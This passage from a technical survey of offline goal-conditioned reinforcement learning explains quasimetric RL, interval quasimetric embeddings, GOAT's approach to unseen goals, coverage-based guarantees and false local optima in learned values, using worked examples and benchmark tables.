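Joining trajectories without bootstrapping takes some other way to pass information between them. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, get it from geometry. With a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, the optimal value is minus the number of steps to the goal, so let d(s, g) = −V(s, g). Going from s to g by way of some state w cannot beat the best route from s to g, and therefore

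d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g).

This is the triangle inequality. A quasimetric is a distance that obeys it, is zero from any state to itself, and may differ between the two directions. Travel times in a city with one-way streets are an example. Wang and colleagues prove that the optimal values for reaching every goal always form a quasimetric, and that every quasimetric is the optimal value function of some environment. The values for a single goal, by contrast, can be any function of the state.

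The triangle inequality holds only for optimal behaviour. For example, in a row of three states, a policy might take the single step when the goal is the next state but stay put when the goal is two states away. The distances from the first state to the second and from the second to the third are then both 1, but the distance from the first to the third is infinite. Bootstrapping passes through the values of imperfect policies before it reaches the optimum, so a network that can represent only quasimetrics may fit those intermediate values badly. Wang and colleagues designed a new objective partly for this reason.

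The inequality limits how long a distance can be, so it stops values from being too low when a route exists. It also gives some protection against the false shortcuts that troubled graph planners. Rearranged, it reads d(s, g) ≥ d(s, w) − d(g, w). If the estimated distance from s to w is 40 steps, and a recorded step leads from g to w, then the estimated distance from s to g must be at least 39 steps. A single false shortcut therefore cannot exist among accurate distances. A whole region can still look falsely close, though, and a function that returns zero for every pair satisfies the inequality, so training must also push the distances up.

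### Pulling states apart

Quasimetric RL pushes them up directly. It solves

maximise the average of d(s, g) over random pairs, subject to d(s, s′) ≤ 1 for every recorded transition from s to s′.

Wang and colleagues compare this to two objects joined by several chains. If you pull the objects apart, the shortest chain goes taut, and the distance between the objects equals its length.

Suppose the data contain the steps A→B and B→C, and a fourth state D that no recorded step enters or leaves. The constraints say that d(A, B) ≤ 1 and d(B, C) ≤ 1, so the triangle inequality gives d(A, C) ≤ 2. Maximisation raises these three distances to 1, 1 and 2. The value of d(A, C) is correct even if A→B and B→C came from different trajectories and no one sampled the pair (A, C) as an example of success. No constraint limits d(A, D), so maximisation increases it without bound.

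Nothing caps d(C, A) either, because the data contain no step backwards. Only three of the twelve ordered pairs in this example have a cap. Wang and colleagues prove that the solution equals the true distance for every pair if the constraints cover all of the environment's transitions. With a fixed dataset, the constraints cover only the recorded transitions, and the solution is the length of the shortest chain in the data.

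The practical version requires only that the average of max(0, d(s, s′) − 1)² over recorded transitions stays below ε², with ε = 0.25 in the experiments. All steps could then measure 1.25, which does little harm because it stretches every route alike. But the average also permits large errors on rare transitions, which matter most for stitching. In a dataset of a million transitions, the squared excesses may add up to 62,500, so a single transition could measure 251 steps if all the others were exact. A smooth network could hardly stretch one step that far, but the loss does not rule it out. Stretching a transition raises the objective most when many routes depend on it, as with a doorway that one trajectory crossed once.

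### A network that cannot break the inequality

An ordinary network trained on distances can violate the triangle inequality badly. Wang and Isola (2022), in *Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings*, built one that cannot. An encoder turns each state into a table of numbers with k rows. To get the distance from u to v, the method takes each row i, draws for every column j the interval from u_ij to v_ij if v_ij is larger (and no interval otherwise), and measures the total length that the intervals cover, counting overlaps once:

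d_i(u, v) = length of the union over j of [u_ij, max(u_ij, v_ij)]

The distance is the sum of these row lengths, or a learned mixture of their maximum and their mean.

For a single row with u = (0, 1, 5) and v = (2, 3, 4), the first two intervals from u to v are [0, 2] and [1, 3], and the third is empty. Their union is [0, 3], so the distance is 3. From v to u, the only nonempty interval is [4, 5], so the distance is 1.

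The triangle inequality follows from how the intervals overlap. Take any point x in the interval from u_ij to w_ij, and let v be a third state. If x is at most v_ij, it lies in the interval from u to v, and if it is larger, it lies in the interval from v to w. The two legs together therefore cover everything the direct trip covers, so the direct trip cannot be longer than the two legs combined. This holds for any encoder output, so training cannot break it. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) describes a simpler construction that uses rectified linear units.

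Wang and Isola prove that the mixture version can represent any quasimetric on finitely many points exactly if all distances are finite. The proof does not cover pairs with no path between them, but Wang and Isola included such pairs in an experiment on links between web pages. They trained several kinds of network on 2.5 million pairs of pages and tested them on held-out pairs. For pairs without a path, the sum version predicted an average distance of 118, against 60 for the best unconstrained network and 54 for the best symmetric distance. For pairs with a path, its average error was 1.3 links, against 2.1 for the unconstrained network.

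This is one of the period's few direct measurements of what a network predicts for unreachable goals, and the difference is in the right direction. But training included correct labels for unreachable pairs, which an offline agent does not have. Quasimetric RL has to rely on its maximisation instead.

### Keeping the distances finite, and lucky steps

Unlimited growth causes trouble in training. Wang and colleagues found that the last layers' weights keep getting larger and that the constraint has to catch up constantly, which slows learning. They therefore maximise a softened version of the distance,

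φ(d) = −100 log(1 + e^(5 − d/100)).

Its slope is 0.99 at a distance of 0, 0.5 at 500 and 0.007 at 1,000, so the objective pushes on short distances at nearly full strength and on distances beyond 1,000 hardly at all. For unconnected pairs, this works like a floor under the value. The objective also does little to separate a goal 3,000 steps away from an unreachable one, a distinction that discounting blurs as well.

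The derivation of quasimetric RL assumes deterministic transitions. If a push opens a jammed door one time in ten and the data contain a successful push, quasimetric RL places the open door one step away, although the agent should expect to need about ten tries. Contrastive RL handles this case better because its score depends on how often an outcome follows an action, and drops by 2.3 when the outcome is ten times rarer.

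Quasimetric RL's default pessimism about goals does not extend to actions either. To choose an action, the method trains a second network to predict the encoded next state and measures the distance from that prediction to the goal. If the predicted and true encodings are within δ of each other in both directions, the triangle inequality keeps the error in the distance to any goal within δ. This bound is useful for recorded actions, but the data provide no check on predictions for untried actions, and a wrong prediction can place the robot next to a goal it has not approached. Wang and colleagues add an imitation term when they train offline.

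Töpperwien and colleagues found quasimetric RL much more sensitive to hyperparameters with this second network than with advantage weighting, which needs only the distances. On a medium ant maze, 59% of hyperparameter settings came within 10% of the best success rate with advantage weighting, compared with 2% with the second network. Wrong predictions for untried actions would explain the difference, but so might other difficulties in training the second network.

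### Which goals each method gives up

Starting from A in the ten-cell maze, the two training objectives have these effects:

| Goal | Kind of pair | True steps | Contrastive RL | Quasimetric RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | in-trajectory | 3 | high score | 3 |
| J | connected cross-trajectory | 4 | pushed down | 4 |
| F | unconnected | 5 | pushed down | no cap |
| K | out-of-data | 5 | never trained, probably low like J | never trained, probably close to J's 4 |
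| Y | impossible | none | pushed down | no cap |

Both get Y right and give up F for the same reason, but they differ on J. K never appears in training, so its value depends on the network. K is next to J and should resemble it, so a network that has placed J correctly has a good chance of placing K correctly too.

If the networks optimize their objectives perfectly, contrastive RL is right about 43 of the 90 ordered pairs of recorded cells, made up of the 11 in-trajectory pairs and the 32 impossible ones. Quasimetric RL also gets the four pairs that need stitching, for a total of 47. Both methods wrongly treat the other 43 pairs as unreachable. In a dataset with thousands of crossing trajectories, pairs that need stitching would be a much larger share of the total, so quasimetric RL would have a much larger advantage.

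Nineteen of those 43 could be recovered by assuming that every step can be undone, because they only need some recorded route in reverse. A symmetric distance makes that assumption. It holds in the maze but fails for a robot that drops a glass or a car that rolls downhill, where it inflates the value estimate. Quasimetric RL does not assume that steps can be undone, so it treats a return trip as unconnected until one is recorded.

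### What the experiments show about the cost

Wang and colleagues measured part of this drawback in MountainCar, a small standard problem in which a weak car has to gather speed in a valley to climb a hill. They divided position and velocity into 160 bins each and recorded about 200,000 steps of random driving. This makes 25,600 states, few enough that they could compute the true shortest routes. They tested each learner from every state, on the original goal at the top of the hill and on nine other goals, using a scale on which a planner that knows the full dynamics scores 100.

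| Learner | Top of the hill | Nine other goals |
|---|---|---|
| Planner using only recorded transitions | 69.2 | 75.9 |
| Quasimetric RL | 95.9 | 85.6 |
| Same objective with a symmetric distance | 96.1 | 73.3 |
| Contrastive RL | 83.9 | 53.8 |
| Q-learning with relabeled goals | 89.3 | 22.1 |
| Q-learning with a quasimetric network | 96.3 | 85.5 |

The planner in the top row treats every unrecorded transition as impossible, and it loses 31 points on one task and 24 on the other. Quasimetric RL scores much higher, even though its objective, taken literally, has the same solution as this planner. This is probably because its network does not store 25,600 separate states, so what it learns about one position and speed carries over to neighbouring ones and fills gaps in the recordings. The physics of a rolling car is smooth, so the gaps it fills are mostly real routes, but a task with a wall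 would be a harder test.

Much of the improvement on this problem comes from the network. With a quasimetric network, ordinary Q-learning's score on the nine goals rose from 22 to 85.5, level with quasimetric RL. Wang and colleagues report that plain Q-learning learns very slowly here, so its low score alone does not prove that its values were inflated. They also tried an ensemble of 64 conservative critics, a pessimistic method built for single tasks. It scored 97.4 when trained only for the hilltop and 14.3 when trained with relabeled goals.

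On D4RL's two-dimensional mazes, where a score of 100 matches a hand-written controller, quasimetric RL averaged 163 on randomly chosen goals, against 151 for contrastive RL and 57 for the conservative ensemble. With the benchmark's single fixed goal, the gap between quasimetric and contrastive RL was wider, at 142 against 62. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the data, which came from agents that were not heading for that goal. A method that looks for the shortest chain of recorded steps avoids the handicap of copying those agents' values. As in the earlier tests, every goal was reachable.

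Later comparisons found that both methods' performance varied by task. Töpperwien and colleagues trained policies the same way for every method, and got the best results from contrastive RL and quasimetric RL in ant mazes and the worst on manipulation. In a medium ant maze, they plotted the learned scores for 65,536 state-goal pairs against straight-line distance. Contrastive RL's scores fell with distance only for nearby goals and were almost flat beyond that, as expected if most distant pairs had been used only as negatives. Quasimetric RL's scores mostly followed straight-line distance, but one separate cluster of pairs got very large distances even when the state and goal were close together on the floor. Töpperwien and colleagues suggest that the robot's pose differs within those pairs or that a wall separates the two places. A wall may only lengthen the route, so some of these goals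 may have been reachable.

In *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Kang, Kim and Oh (2026) found that quasimetric RL almost never succeeded on manipulation tasks. They separated the effects of the network and the objective by swapping them between methods.

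## 2023: Evidence that pessimism blocks goals outside the data

Contrastive and quasimetric RL both treat goal F in the ten-cell maze as unreachable, although the agent could get there in five steps. *Actionable Models* instead treats untried actions as failures. Most earlier offline work had tested only goals like those in the dataset, so it was unclear how much such pessimism hurt performance on other goals. In *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested goals outside the data. They concluded that pessimism about values makes an agent worse at reaching such goals, and that imitating the best of the recorded actions works better.

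### Training goals on half a circle

In the simplest experiment, a point moves on an empty plane. The state s is the point's position, the goal g is another position, and an action moves the point by up to 1 along each axis. The best policy moves toward the goal by taking g − s as its action, with each coordinate clipped to [−1, 1]. This rule works for every goal, so an agent that learns it from a few goals can reach all the others.

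The training trajectories mostly lead to goals on the upper half of a circle with radius 10. The test goals lie on the whole of that circle, so about half of them are in a region with little or no data, and on a second circle of radius 20, entirely outside the first. Yang and colleagues used three datasets (ten clean expert trajectories, ten noisy ones and fifty noisy ones) and compared five learners:

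- imitation, which copies the recorded actions, using the goal that each trajectory was pursuing;
- relabeled imitation, which does the same with states the trajectory later reached as goals;
- weighted imitation (a method called WGCSL), which also learns a value function and gives more weight to actions that brought the agent closer to the goal;
- an unpenalised critic, which trains the policy to pick whatever action has the highest learned Q-value;
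- a conservative critic, which adds the penalty of conservative Q-learning on unseen actions.

The success rates, averaged over five random seeds, are percentages:

| Learner | 10 clean, radius 10 | 10 clean, radius 20 | 10 noisy, radius 10 | 10 noisy, radius 20 | 50 noisy, radius 10 | 50 noisy, radius 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 67 | 45 | 29 | 6 | 57 | 10 |
| Relabeled imitation | 72 | 3 | 66 | 12 | 98 | 33 |
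| Weighted imitation | 82 | 40 | 94 | 53 | 96 | 81 |
| Unpenalised critic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 16 |
| Conservative critic | 39 | 1 | 52 | 16 | 84 | 75 |

Weighted imitation came first in four of the six columns and close to first in the other two. Plain imitation matched it at radius 20 on clean data, but its performance dropped sharply on noisy recordings because it copied the noise.

On clean data, the conservative critic's trajectories stayed in the upper half of the plane. An agent that reached every upper goal and no lower one would score about 50% at radius 10, so the conservative critic's 39% is consistent with reaching only upper goals. The unpenalised critic did worst. Yang and colleagues attribute this to overestimated values for unseen actions, which made the agent avoid the recorded actions and take odd paths. With ten trajectories it also failed on the upper goals, so unseen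 actions caused errors even when the goals were familiar.

### How much pessimism is too much

As in *Actionable Models*, the conservative critic's training lowers the values of unseen actions, but here only for goals that the recordings reached. This probably explains the critic's failure. In the clean data, these goals are in the upper half, so the recorded moves go up or sideways and a downward move counts as unseen. The network is therefore trained on many examples in which moving down has a low value and almost none in which it has a high one. When the goal is at the bottom of the circle, the network has to extrapolate and can easily assign moving down a low value there too. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, but the conservative critic did better on noisy data, which contain more varied moves.

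Yang and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty. With fifty noisy trajectories, the success rates were:

| Penalty strength | Radius 10 | Radius 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the unpenalised critic) | 60 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 77 | 46 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 66 |
| 1 | 84 | 75 |
| 2 | 76 | 52 |
| 5 | 57 | 21 |

Every goal at radius 20 is outside the data, yet a moderate penalty raised success there from 16% to 75%. A strong penalty removed nearly all of that gain. With only ten clean trajectories, success at radius 20 never exceeded 9% at any penalty strength. The experiment therefore supports only a narrower claim about pessimism, that a penalty on actions blocks new goals when it is strong or the data are scarce, and that having no penalty can be even worse.

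### A bound with four terms

To explain why weighted imitation generalises, Yang and colleagues treat goal-reaching as supervised learning. The input is a pair of state and goal, and the output is an action. Training pairs come from a distribution S and test pairs from a different distribution T. Since nobody has the true expert policy, the learner imitates a surrogate expert, which is the recorded behaviour after reweighting. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value that the learned policy loses on the test pairs, compared with the expert, is at most

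[2R / (1 − γ)²] × [ε₁ + ε₂ + d₁(T, S) + √((log 2|Π| + log(1/δ)) / 2m)]

where R is the largest reward and the four terms in the second bracket are:

- **ε₁, the imitation loss:** how much the learned policy differs from the surrogate expert on the training data. Training reduces this directly.
- **ε₂, the expert gap:** how much the surrogate differs from the true expert. Giving more weight to good actions and discarding poor ones reduces it.
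- **d₁(T, S), the distribution shift:** twice the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of pairs. It is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they do not overlap.
- **The sampling error:** this falls as the number of training examples m grows and rises with the number of candidate policies |Π|. Yang and colleagues use this term to justify hindsight relabeling, which produces more examples from the same recordings.

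The bound is very loose at the paper's own settings. The reward is 1 for every step the agent spends at the goal and γ is 0.98, so no policy can earn more than 1 / (1 − 0.98) = 50 or fall short of the best policy by more than 50. The factor in front is 2 / 0.02² = 5,000, so the four terms must add up to less than 0.01 before the bound rules anything out. If all training goals are on the right side of a table and all test goals are on the left, the shift term alone is 2 and contributes 10,000 to the bound, which therefore does not rule out complete failure on the goals the theory is meant to cover.

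The bound still identifies quantities worth reducing, but it doesn't explain why weighted imitation succeeds on the lower half of the circle. That success presumably comes from the simplicity of the rule "head for the goal" and the tendency of a network to extend it smoothly, neither of which appears in the bound.

### Spreading the weight evenly

The test distribution is unknown, so nobody can minimise the shift term directly. Yang and colleagues consider the worst case instead. They prove that a uniform training distribution minimises the largest shift that can arise from any test distribution whose density on each pair stays below some cap.

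Suppose there are four state-goal pairs, and the test distribution can put at most half of its probability on any one of them. The worst test distribution puts 0.5 on each of two pairs. If training gives each pair a probability of 0.25, any two pairs total 0.5, and d₁ is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. If training gives the pairs probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the worst test distribution picks the two rare ones, and d₁ rises to 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6. Giving rare pairs more weight in training lowers this worst-case d₁.

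However, reweighting only multiplies existing probabilities, so a fifth pair that never occurs in the data still has probability zero whatever its weight. Training uniformly therefore helps with rare goals but doesn't directly help with absent ones, such as goals in the empty lower half of the circle.

### Optimistic about goals, pessimistic about actions

The method that came out of this analysis is GOAT. Like its predecessor WGCSL, it trains a policy to copy recorded actions for relabeled goals, with a weight on every example:

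weight = u(s, g) × exp(2A) × e(A)

The middle factor is the usual advantage weighting, with A = r + γV(s′, g) − V(s, g). GOAT averages five Q-networks to get V. Suppose V(s, g) is 20 and the reward is 0. If the action leads to a state valued at 21, A is 0.98 × 21 − 20 = 0.58, and the exponential gives a weight of 3.2. If the next state is valued at 19, A is −1.38 and the weight is 0.06. GOAT caps this factor at 10.

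The data selection factor e(A) is 1 for actions whose advantage is above a threshold and 0.05 for the rest. On most tasks the threshold rises during training until only the best fifth of recent actions keep full weight. Yang and colleagues included this factor because recordings often contain several ways to reach the same goal, and a policy that averages two good routes can fail to follow either. In the example, the worse action's weight falls to about 0.003, a thousandth of the better one's.

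The uncertainty weight u(s, g) moves training closer to uniform by giving rare state-goal pairs more weight. Counting how often pairs occur is impractical when there are many dimensions, so GOAT uses the disagreement between its five networks, which tends to be large where data are scarce. On the plane, Yang and colleagues measured this disagreement across a grid of goals and found that it was smallest near the recorded goals. The weight rises from 0.5 when the networks agree to 1 when they disagree strongly. A rare pair therefore counts at most twice as much as a common one, which moves training only part of the way toward the uniform distribution in the theorem. When Yang and colleagues ranked 10,000 training examples by weight, those with higher weights had more distant goals and larger imitation errors.

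The graph planner of 2019 combined three networks to avoid false shortcuts, whereas GOAT trains harder on the pairs where its networks disagree. Yang and colleagues describe GOAT as optimistic in choosing goals and pessimistic in choosing actions. It is pessimistic in that it imitates only recorded actions, but its optimism does not involve assigning high values to unseen goals. The networks learn only from goals that the same trajectory later reached, and their values only determine how much each recorded action counts in training. When a user asks for a new goal, the policy network acts without using any value, so an inflated value for that goal would do no harm.

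### Nine familiar tasks and seventeen new ones

Yang and colleagues then built a benchmark from simulated robot tasks, in which an arm reaches, pushes, slides or lifts objects and a hand brings its fingers together. They collected data with an agent trained online, added noise and random actions, and for most task groups kept only trajectories inside one region. In one group, the box starts and stays on the right side of the table in all the data. The familiar task is to push it from one spot on the right side to another, and the three new tasks are to push it from right to left, left to right and left to left. The benchmark has 9 familiar and 17 new tasks, with 200 random goals per task and five seeds.

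The comparison also includes GoFAR. In 2022 Ma, Yan and colleagues, in *How Far I’ll Go*, had introduced this method, which weights recorded actions but does without relabeled goals. An ensemble method called MSG chooses the action with the best average value minus a multiple of the networks' disagreement. In this table, the last column divides the second score by the first:

| Learner | Familiar tasks (%) | New tasks (%) | Share kept |
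|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT with lowered values | 91.2 | 70.9 | 78% |
| GOAT | 90.3 | 67.9 | 75% |
| Weighted imitation (WGCSL) | 88.1 | 62.1 | 70% |
| Implicit Q-learning, relabeled | 89.3 | 60.0 | 67% |
| Conservative critic | 68.7 | 46.5 | 68% |
| MSG, relabeled | 68.5 | 43.1 | 63% |
| GoFAR | 83.3 | 40.5 | 49% |
| Relabeled imitation | 62.3 | 28.8 | 46% |
| Unpenalised critic | 44.6 | 23.7 | 53% |
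| Imitation | 59.5 | 21.7 | 36% |

GOAT clearly reached the most new goals. It is harder to blame pessimism for the conservative critic's lower score, because the critic kept about as large a share of its success when the goals were new as weighted imitation and implicit Q-learning did, and much of its deficit was already there on familiar goals. It failed almost completely at the hand task and did badly at sliding, whether the goals were new or not. GoFAR, a weighted imitation method, lost more than half of its success on new goals. Yang and colleagues suspect this was due to the lack of relabeling, and adding it raised GoFAR's score on new goals by a large margin.

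The conservative critic's results also varied by task. When the task was to pick up an object on one side of the table and place it on the other, the conservative critic fell from 92% on familiar goals to an average of 84% on new ones, while implicit Q-learning fell from 89% to 69%. When the task was to lift an object higher than in the data, the conservative critic fell from 100% to 45% and GOAT from 100% to 72%. For pushing across the table, the conservative critic fell from 83% to about 40% and GOAT from 96% to 69%.

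The clearest sign that pessimism itself can hurt comes from varying the multiple in MSG:

| Multiple of disagreement subtracted | Familiar tasks (%) | New tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1 | 41.0 |
| 3 | 65.4 | 42.4 |
| 5 | 68.5 | 43.1 |
| 7 | 69.9 | 39.4 |

Going from 5 to 7 improved results on familiar goals but worsened them on new ones, a loss that Yang and colleagues had predicted. The loss was under four points, much less than the 25-point gap between GOAT and the best setting of MSG.

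The learners also differed after offline training. Yang and colleagues pretrained agents on the right side of the table and then let them practise online over the whole table. The GOAT agent improved fastest. The agent with a conservative critic improved slowly, but so did a plain advantage-weighted agent.

### Which parts of GOAT did the work

To find out what mattered, Yang and colleagues started from plain imitation and added one component at a time. The average success rate on the 17 new tasks went up as follows:

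| Component added | Success (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 21.7 | |
| Relabeled goals | 28.8 | +7.1 |
| Advantage weight | 53.1 | +24.3 |
| Data selection | 62.1 | +9.0 |
| Five value networks | 63.4 | +1.3 |
| Uncertainty weight | 67.9 | +4.5 |
| Lowered values | 70.9 | +3.0 |

The two components that pick out good actions account for 33 of the 49 points gained, while the uncertainty weight, which represents optimism about goals, accounts for 4.5. The order in which components are added can affect these numbers, but the gap is large. Yang and colleagues also had to tune the uncertainty weight for each group of tasks and call it unstable. But a related test gives some support to optimism about goals. When they gave more weight to nearby goals instead, success on new tasks fell from 62.1% to 59.5%.

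The last component does not fit the slogan well. It learns Q by expectile regression with κ at 0.1 or 0.3 instead of the usual 0.9, which pulls estimates towards the minimum. In the earlier example with targets of −10 and −20, κ = 0.1 would give −19. The lower κ made GOAT's value function more pessimistic, yet its success on new goals improved by three points. Weighted imitation without the ensemble also improved by three points, and did better the lower κ was. Adding the penalty of conservative Q-learning to weighted imitation did not help. Pessimism in the values that rank recorded actions seems compatible with reaching new goals. It matters more whether the agent then searches for the action with the highest value, as the critic-based methods do, or copies an action from the data.

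How the learner estimates the advantage also matters. When Yang and colleagues replaced GOAT's Q-networks with networks that learn only V(s, g), success on new tasks dropped from 67.9% to 51.4%, a bigger change than the uncertainty weight produced. The hand task was an exception.

### When there is a wall

Like the point on the plane, all of these new goals can be reached in much the same way as the recorded goals. Yang and colleagues assume this in their analysis by taking the expert policy to be stable, so that it generalises well across state-goal pairs. They argue that generalisation is meaningless otherwise. The assumption is reasonable for a study of generalisation, but it limits what the results imply about inflated values.

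To see the limit, take the half-circle data and imagine three worlds. The first is the open plane. In the second, a long wall runs across the lower half, three units below the start, with one opening 12 units to the right. In the third, the wall has no opening. No recorded trajectory comes near the wall, so the dataset is the same in all three. For a goal ten units straight down, the best action and the correct value are nevertheless different:

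| World | Best route to the goal | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Open plane | straight down | 10 |
| Wall with an opening | right to the opening, then back | 24 |
| Closed wall | none | never |

A learner given the same data and random seed produces the same policy in each world. A policy that heads straight down is right on the open plane but gets stuck at the wall in the other two worlds. A policy that stays in the upper half fails in the first two worlds and loses nothing in the third, where success is impossible. No training rule can be right in all three without further information or assumptions, and weighted imitation in effect assumes the open plane.

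That assumption holds in the benchmark. Its regions are divided by lines on an open table or by distances and heights, with no obstacle between the familiar and new sides. Like the earlier tests, the benchmark includes no impossible goals.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Swapped goal-conditioned offline reinforcement learning*, explicitly assume that every goal in an environment is reachable from every state. Their method needs this assumption because it swaps goals between randomly chosen trajectories so that bootstrapping can connect the start of one to the goal of another. They also illustrate a case where the assumption fails because the trajectories cannot lead to the swapped goals. As a safeguard, they keep the policy close to recorded actions and hold values between zero and minus the longest allowed number of steps. This limits the size of the errors, but values within that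 range can still be inflated for goals the agent cannot reach.

A second gap in the argument is that the conservative baseline penalised only unseen actions, lowering their values for goals taken from later in the same trajectory. Its loss never compares a reachable goal with an unreachable one, and it omits the random goals and goal chaining used in *Actionable Models*. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about penalties on goals themselves, which researchers tried from 2024 on.

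Penalizing a goal can affect behaviour differently from penalizing unseen actions. If three actions toward a goal have values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, a goal penalty that lowers each by 0.3 doesn't change which action an agent already pursuing that goal picks. If only the first action is unseen, an action penalty that lowers its value by 0.3 makes the agent pick the second instead. Lowering a goal's value matters when something compares goals, as a planner does when it chooses a waypoint, or when bootstrapping carries the lowered value back to earlier states and lowers some actions there more than others. The evidence against the conservative critic concerns the choice of actions, so it does not show that giving a goal a low value makes the goal harder to reach.

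### What theory promises for covered goals

Theoretical guarantees are firmer where the data contain a route to the goal. GoFAR trains the agent to spend its time in the same states as an imaginary expert that can teleport to the goal, as far as the environment's dynamics allow. Offline, the agent is rewarded for being where the expert would be and penalized for visiting states and actions in different proportions from the data. Ma and colleagues solve this in two separate steps, first learning a value function and then using it to weight recorded actions.

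The guarantee depends on how often the best policy under the penalty visits each combination of state, action and goal, relative to how often the data contain it. If this ratio never exceeds some number M, the learned policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded examples, so four times as much data halves the shortfall.

Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Provably Efficient Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, found two weaknesses in this result. First, it compares the agent with the best policy under the penalty. With the penalty at full weight, as in GoFAR, that policy can be worse than the true optimum by a fixed amount, however much data there is. Second, it assumes that the first step learns the value function without error. Zhu and Zhang fixed both by shrinking the penalty's weight as the dataset grows and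 accounting for errors in the value function. When transitions are random, they also had to learn a model of the transitions first, because the original calculation overestimates in that case.

Their data requirement, single-policy concentrability, is an exact form of the coverage condition that Che describes. A policy π meets it if there is a finite number C such that

d(s, a, g) / μ(s, a, g) ≤ C for every state, action and goal,

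where d is how often π visits the combination and μ is how often the data contain it. The learner needs this only for one near-optimal policy, while older theory often asked for it for every policy at once.

The ten-cell maze has seven recorded steps. Suppose training assigns each step a goal uniformly at random, and ignore discounting and the time after arrival. The best route from A to J has four steps, right at A and B, then down at C and H. The policy spends a quarter of its time on each, and each makes up a seventh of the data. The ratio is (1/4) / (1/7) = 1.75, so J is covered, even though no single trajectory goes there from A. The best route to F requires a step right from D, which is not in the data. The denominator is then zero, so no finite bound on the ratio exists and the guarantee does not apply.

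Coverage can also be thin. If a 200-step route passes through a doorway that appears once in a million recorded steps, the ratio there is (1/200) / (1/1,000,000) = 5,000. The error bound grows in proportion to C, so it gives only a weak guarantee for such a route, even though the data covers it.

How training assigns goals also matters, because the condition applies to each combination of state, action and goal. If relabeling uses only later states on the same trajectory, as GOAT's does, the step from A never appears with J as its goal. The ratio for that combination is then infinite, and the guarantee does not cover a route that the recordings contain only in pieces. Using random goals restores the guarantee, but training then also includes unconnected pairs.

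Zhu and Zhang's guarantee is weak in absolute terms. The error bound shrinks as N to the power −1/12, where N is the dataset size, so halving it takes 4,096 times as much data. They note that faster rates are known, but under stronger assumptions or with training procedures that are harder to run. In their experiments on five robot tasks with three seeds each, the best penalty weights were between 0.05 and 0.5. On the picking task, the return was 20.7 with a weight of 0.2 and 18.2 with a weight of 1. On the other tasks, the differences were mostly within the noise.

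Pessimism about actions looked like a reasonable choice for goals that the data cover. Ma and colleagues tested five methods on six simulated tasks, using recordings of mostly random actions, with expert recordings added where the random ones did not cover the desired goals well enough. GoFAR had the best average rank, and their version of *Actionable Models*, with its conservative penalty and goal chaining, came second. *Actionable Models* had a higher return than weighted imitation on four of the six tasks, including 17.2 against 10.0 on picking. Weighted imitation did better on sliding and on the hand task, where the conservative method had a return of zero.

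## 2023 and 2024: False peaks in learned values, and a benchmark for joining trajectories

*Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration* (Bagatella and Martius, 2023) examined the learned values an agent follows, which a success rate doesn't show. It found states where the value is higher than anywhere nearby, although the goal is somewhere else. An agent that follows the values stops at these states.

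### Data from a curious agent

An agent without a task collected the data by training an ensemble of networks to predict the next state and looking for situations in which their predictions disagreed. It collected 200,000 steps in each of four simulated environments, about two hours of experience at 30 steps per second. In a large maze, a point mass starts in one corner and has to reach goals in distant corners. In a room with four buttons, it has to press three of them in the right order. In the third environment, a robot arm pushes a box to a target, and in the fourth, a robot arm operates seven objects in a kitchen.

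Three quarters of the training goals were later states on the same trajectory, on average about five steps ahead, and the rest were random states from the dataset. Bagatella and Martius compared four ways of learning values on the 1/0 scale. TD3 is an actor-critic method with no offline safeguards. CRR trains its policy by weighted imitation. MBPO adds transitions predicted by the learned dynamics model, and MOPO also applies a penalty where that model is uncertain. The success rates are percentages, averaged over nine runs:

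| Value learner | Actions chosen by | Maze | Buttons | Pushing | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | policy network | 14.4 | 26.7 | 8.3 | 11.0 |
| CRR | policy network | 17.3 | 5.5 | 8.3 | 33.1 |
| MBPO | policy network | 0.0 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 14.3 |
| MOPO | policy network | 4.9 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| TD3 | planning | 30.1 | 23.2 | 69.3 | 37.9 |
| CRR | planning | 3.1 | 32.1 | 19.0 | 20.6 |
| MBPO | planning | 6.0 | 6.8 | 71.9 | 22.2 |
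| MOPO | planning | 2.5 | 2.5 | 88.4 | 44.4 |
| TD3 | planning on corrected values | 70.5 | 41.0 | 64.7 | 36.5 |

With policy networks, the methods with offline safeguards had no consistent advantage over TD3. Bagatella and Martius suspect this is because curious exploration covers the state space evenly, leaving fewer unfamiliar actions whose values can be overestimated. Still, no policy network succeeded more than about a third of the time. The researchers prove that in a deterministic environment, a policy that exactly follows optimal values always reaches a reachable goal. So if the networks followed their learned values well, those values must have been wrong.

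### A peak that should not exist

Fix a goal g. Bagatella and Martius call a state s* a local optimum if

highest V(s, g) over all states > V(s*, g) > highest V(s′, g) over the other states reachable from s* in one step.

A local optimum is a state that looks better than every state the agent can reach next but is not the best overall. Its depth is the number of steps within which the agent finds nothing better.

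Consider a corridor of seven cells with the goal at the right-hand end and γ = 0.9. The learned values are exact except at cell 3:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Learned value | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |

An agent that always moves to the cell with the highest value walks from cell 1 to cell 3 and stays there. If it cannot stand still, it moves back and forth between cells 3 and 4. Cell 6, the nearest cell with a higher value, is three steps away, so this local optimum has depth 2.

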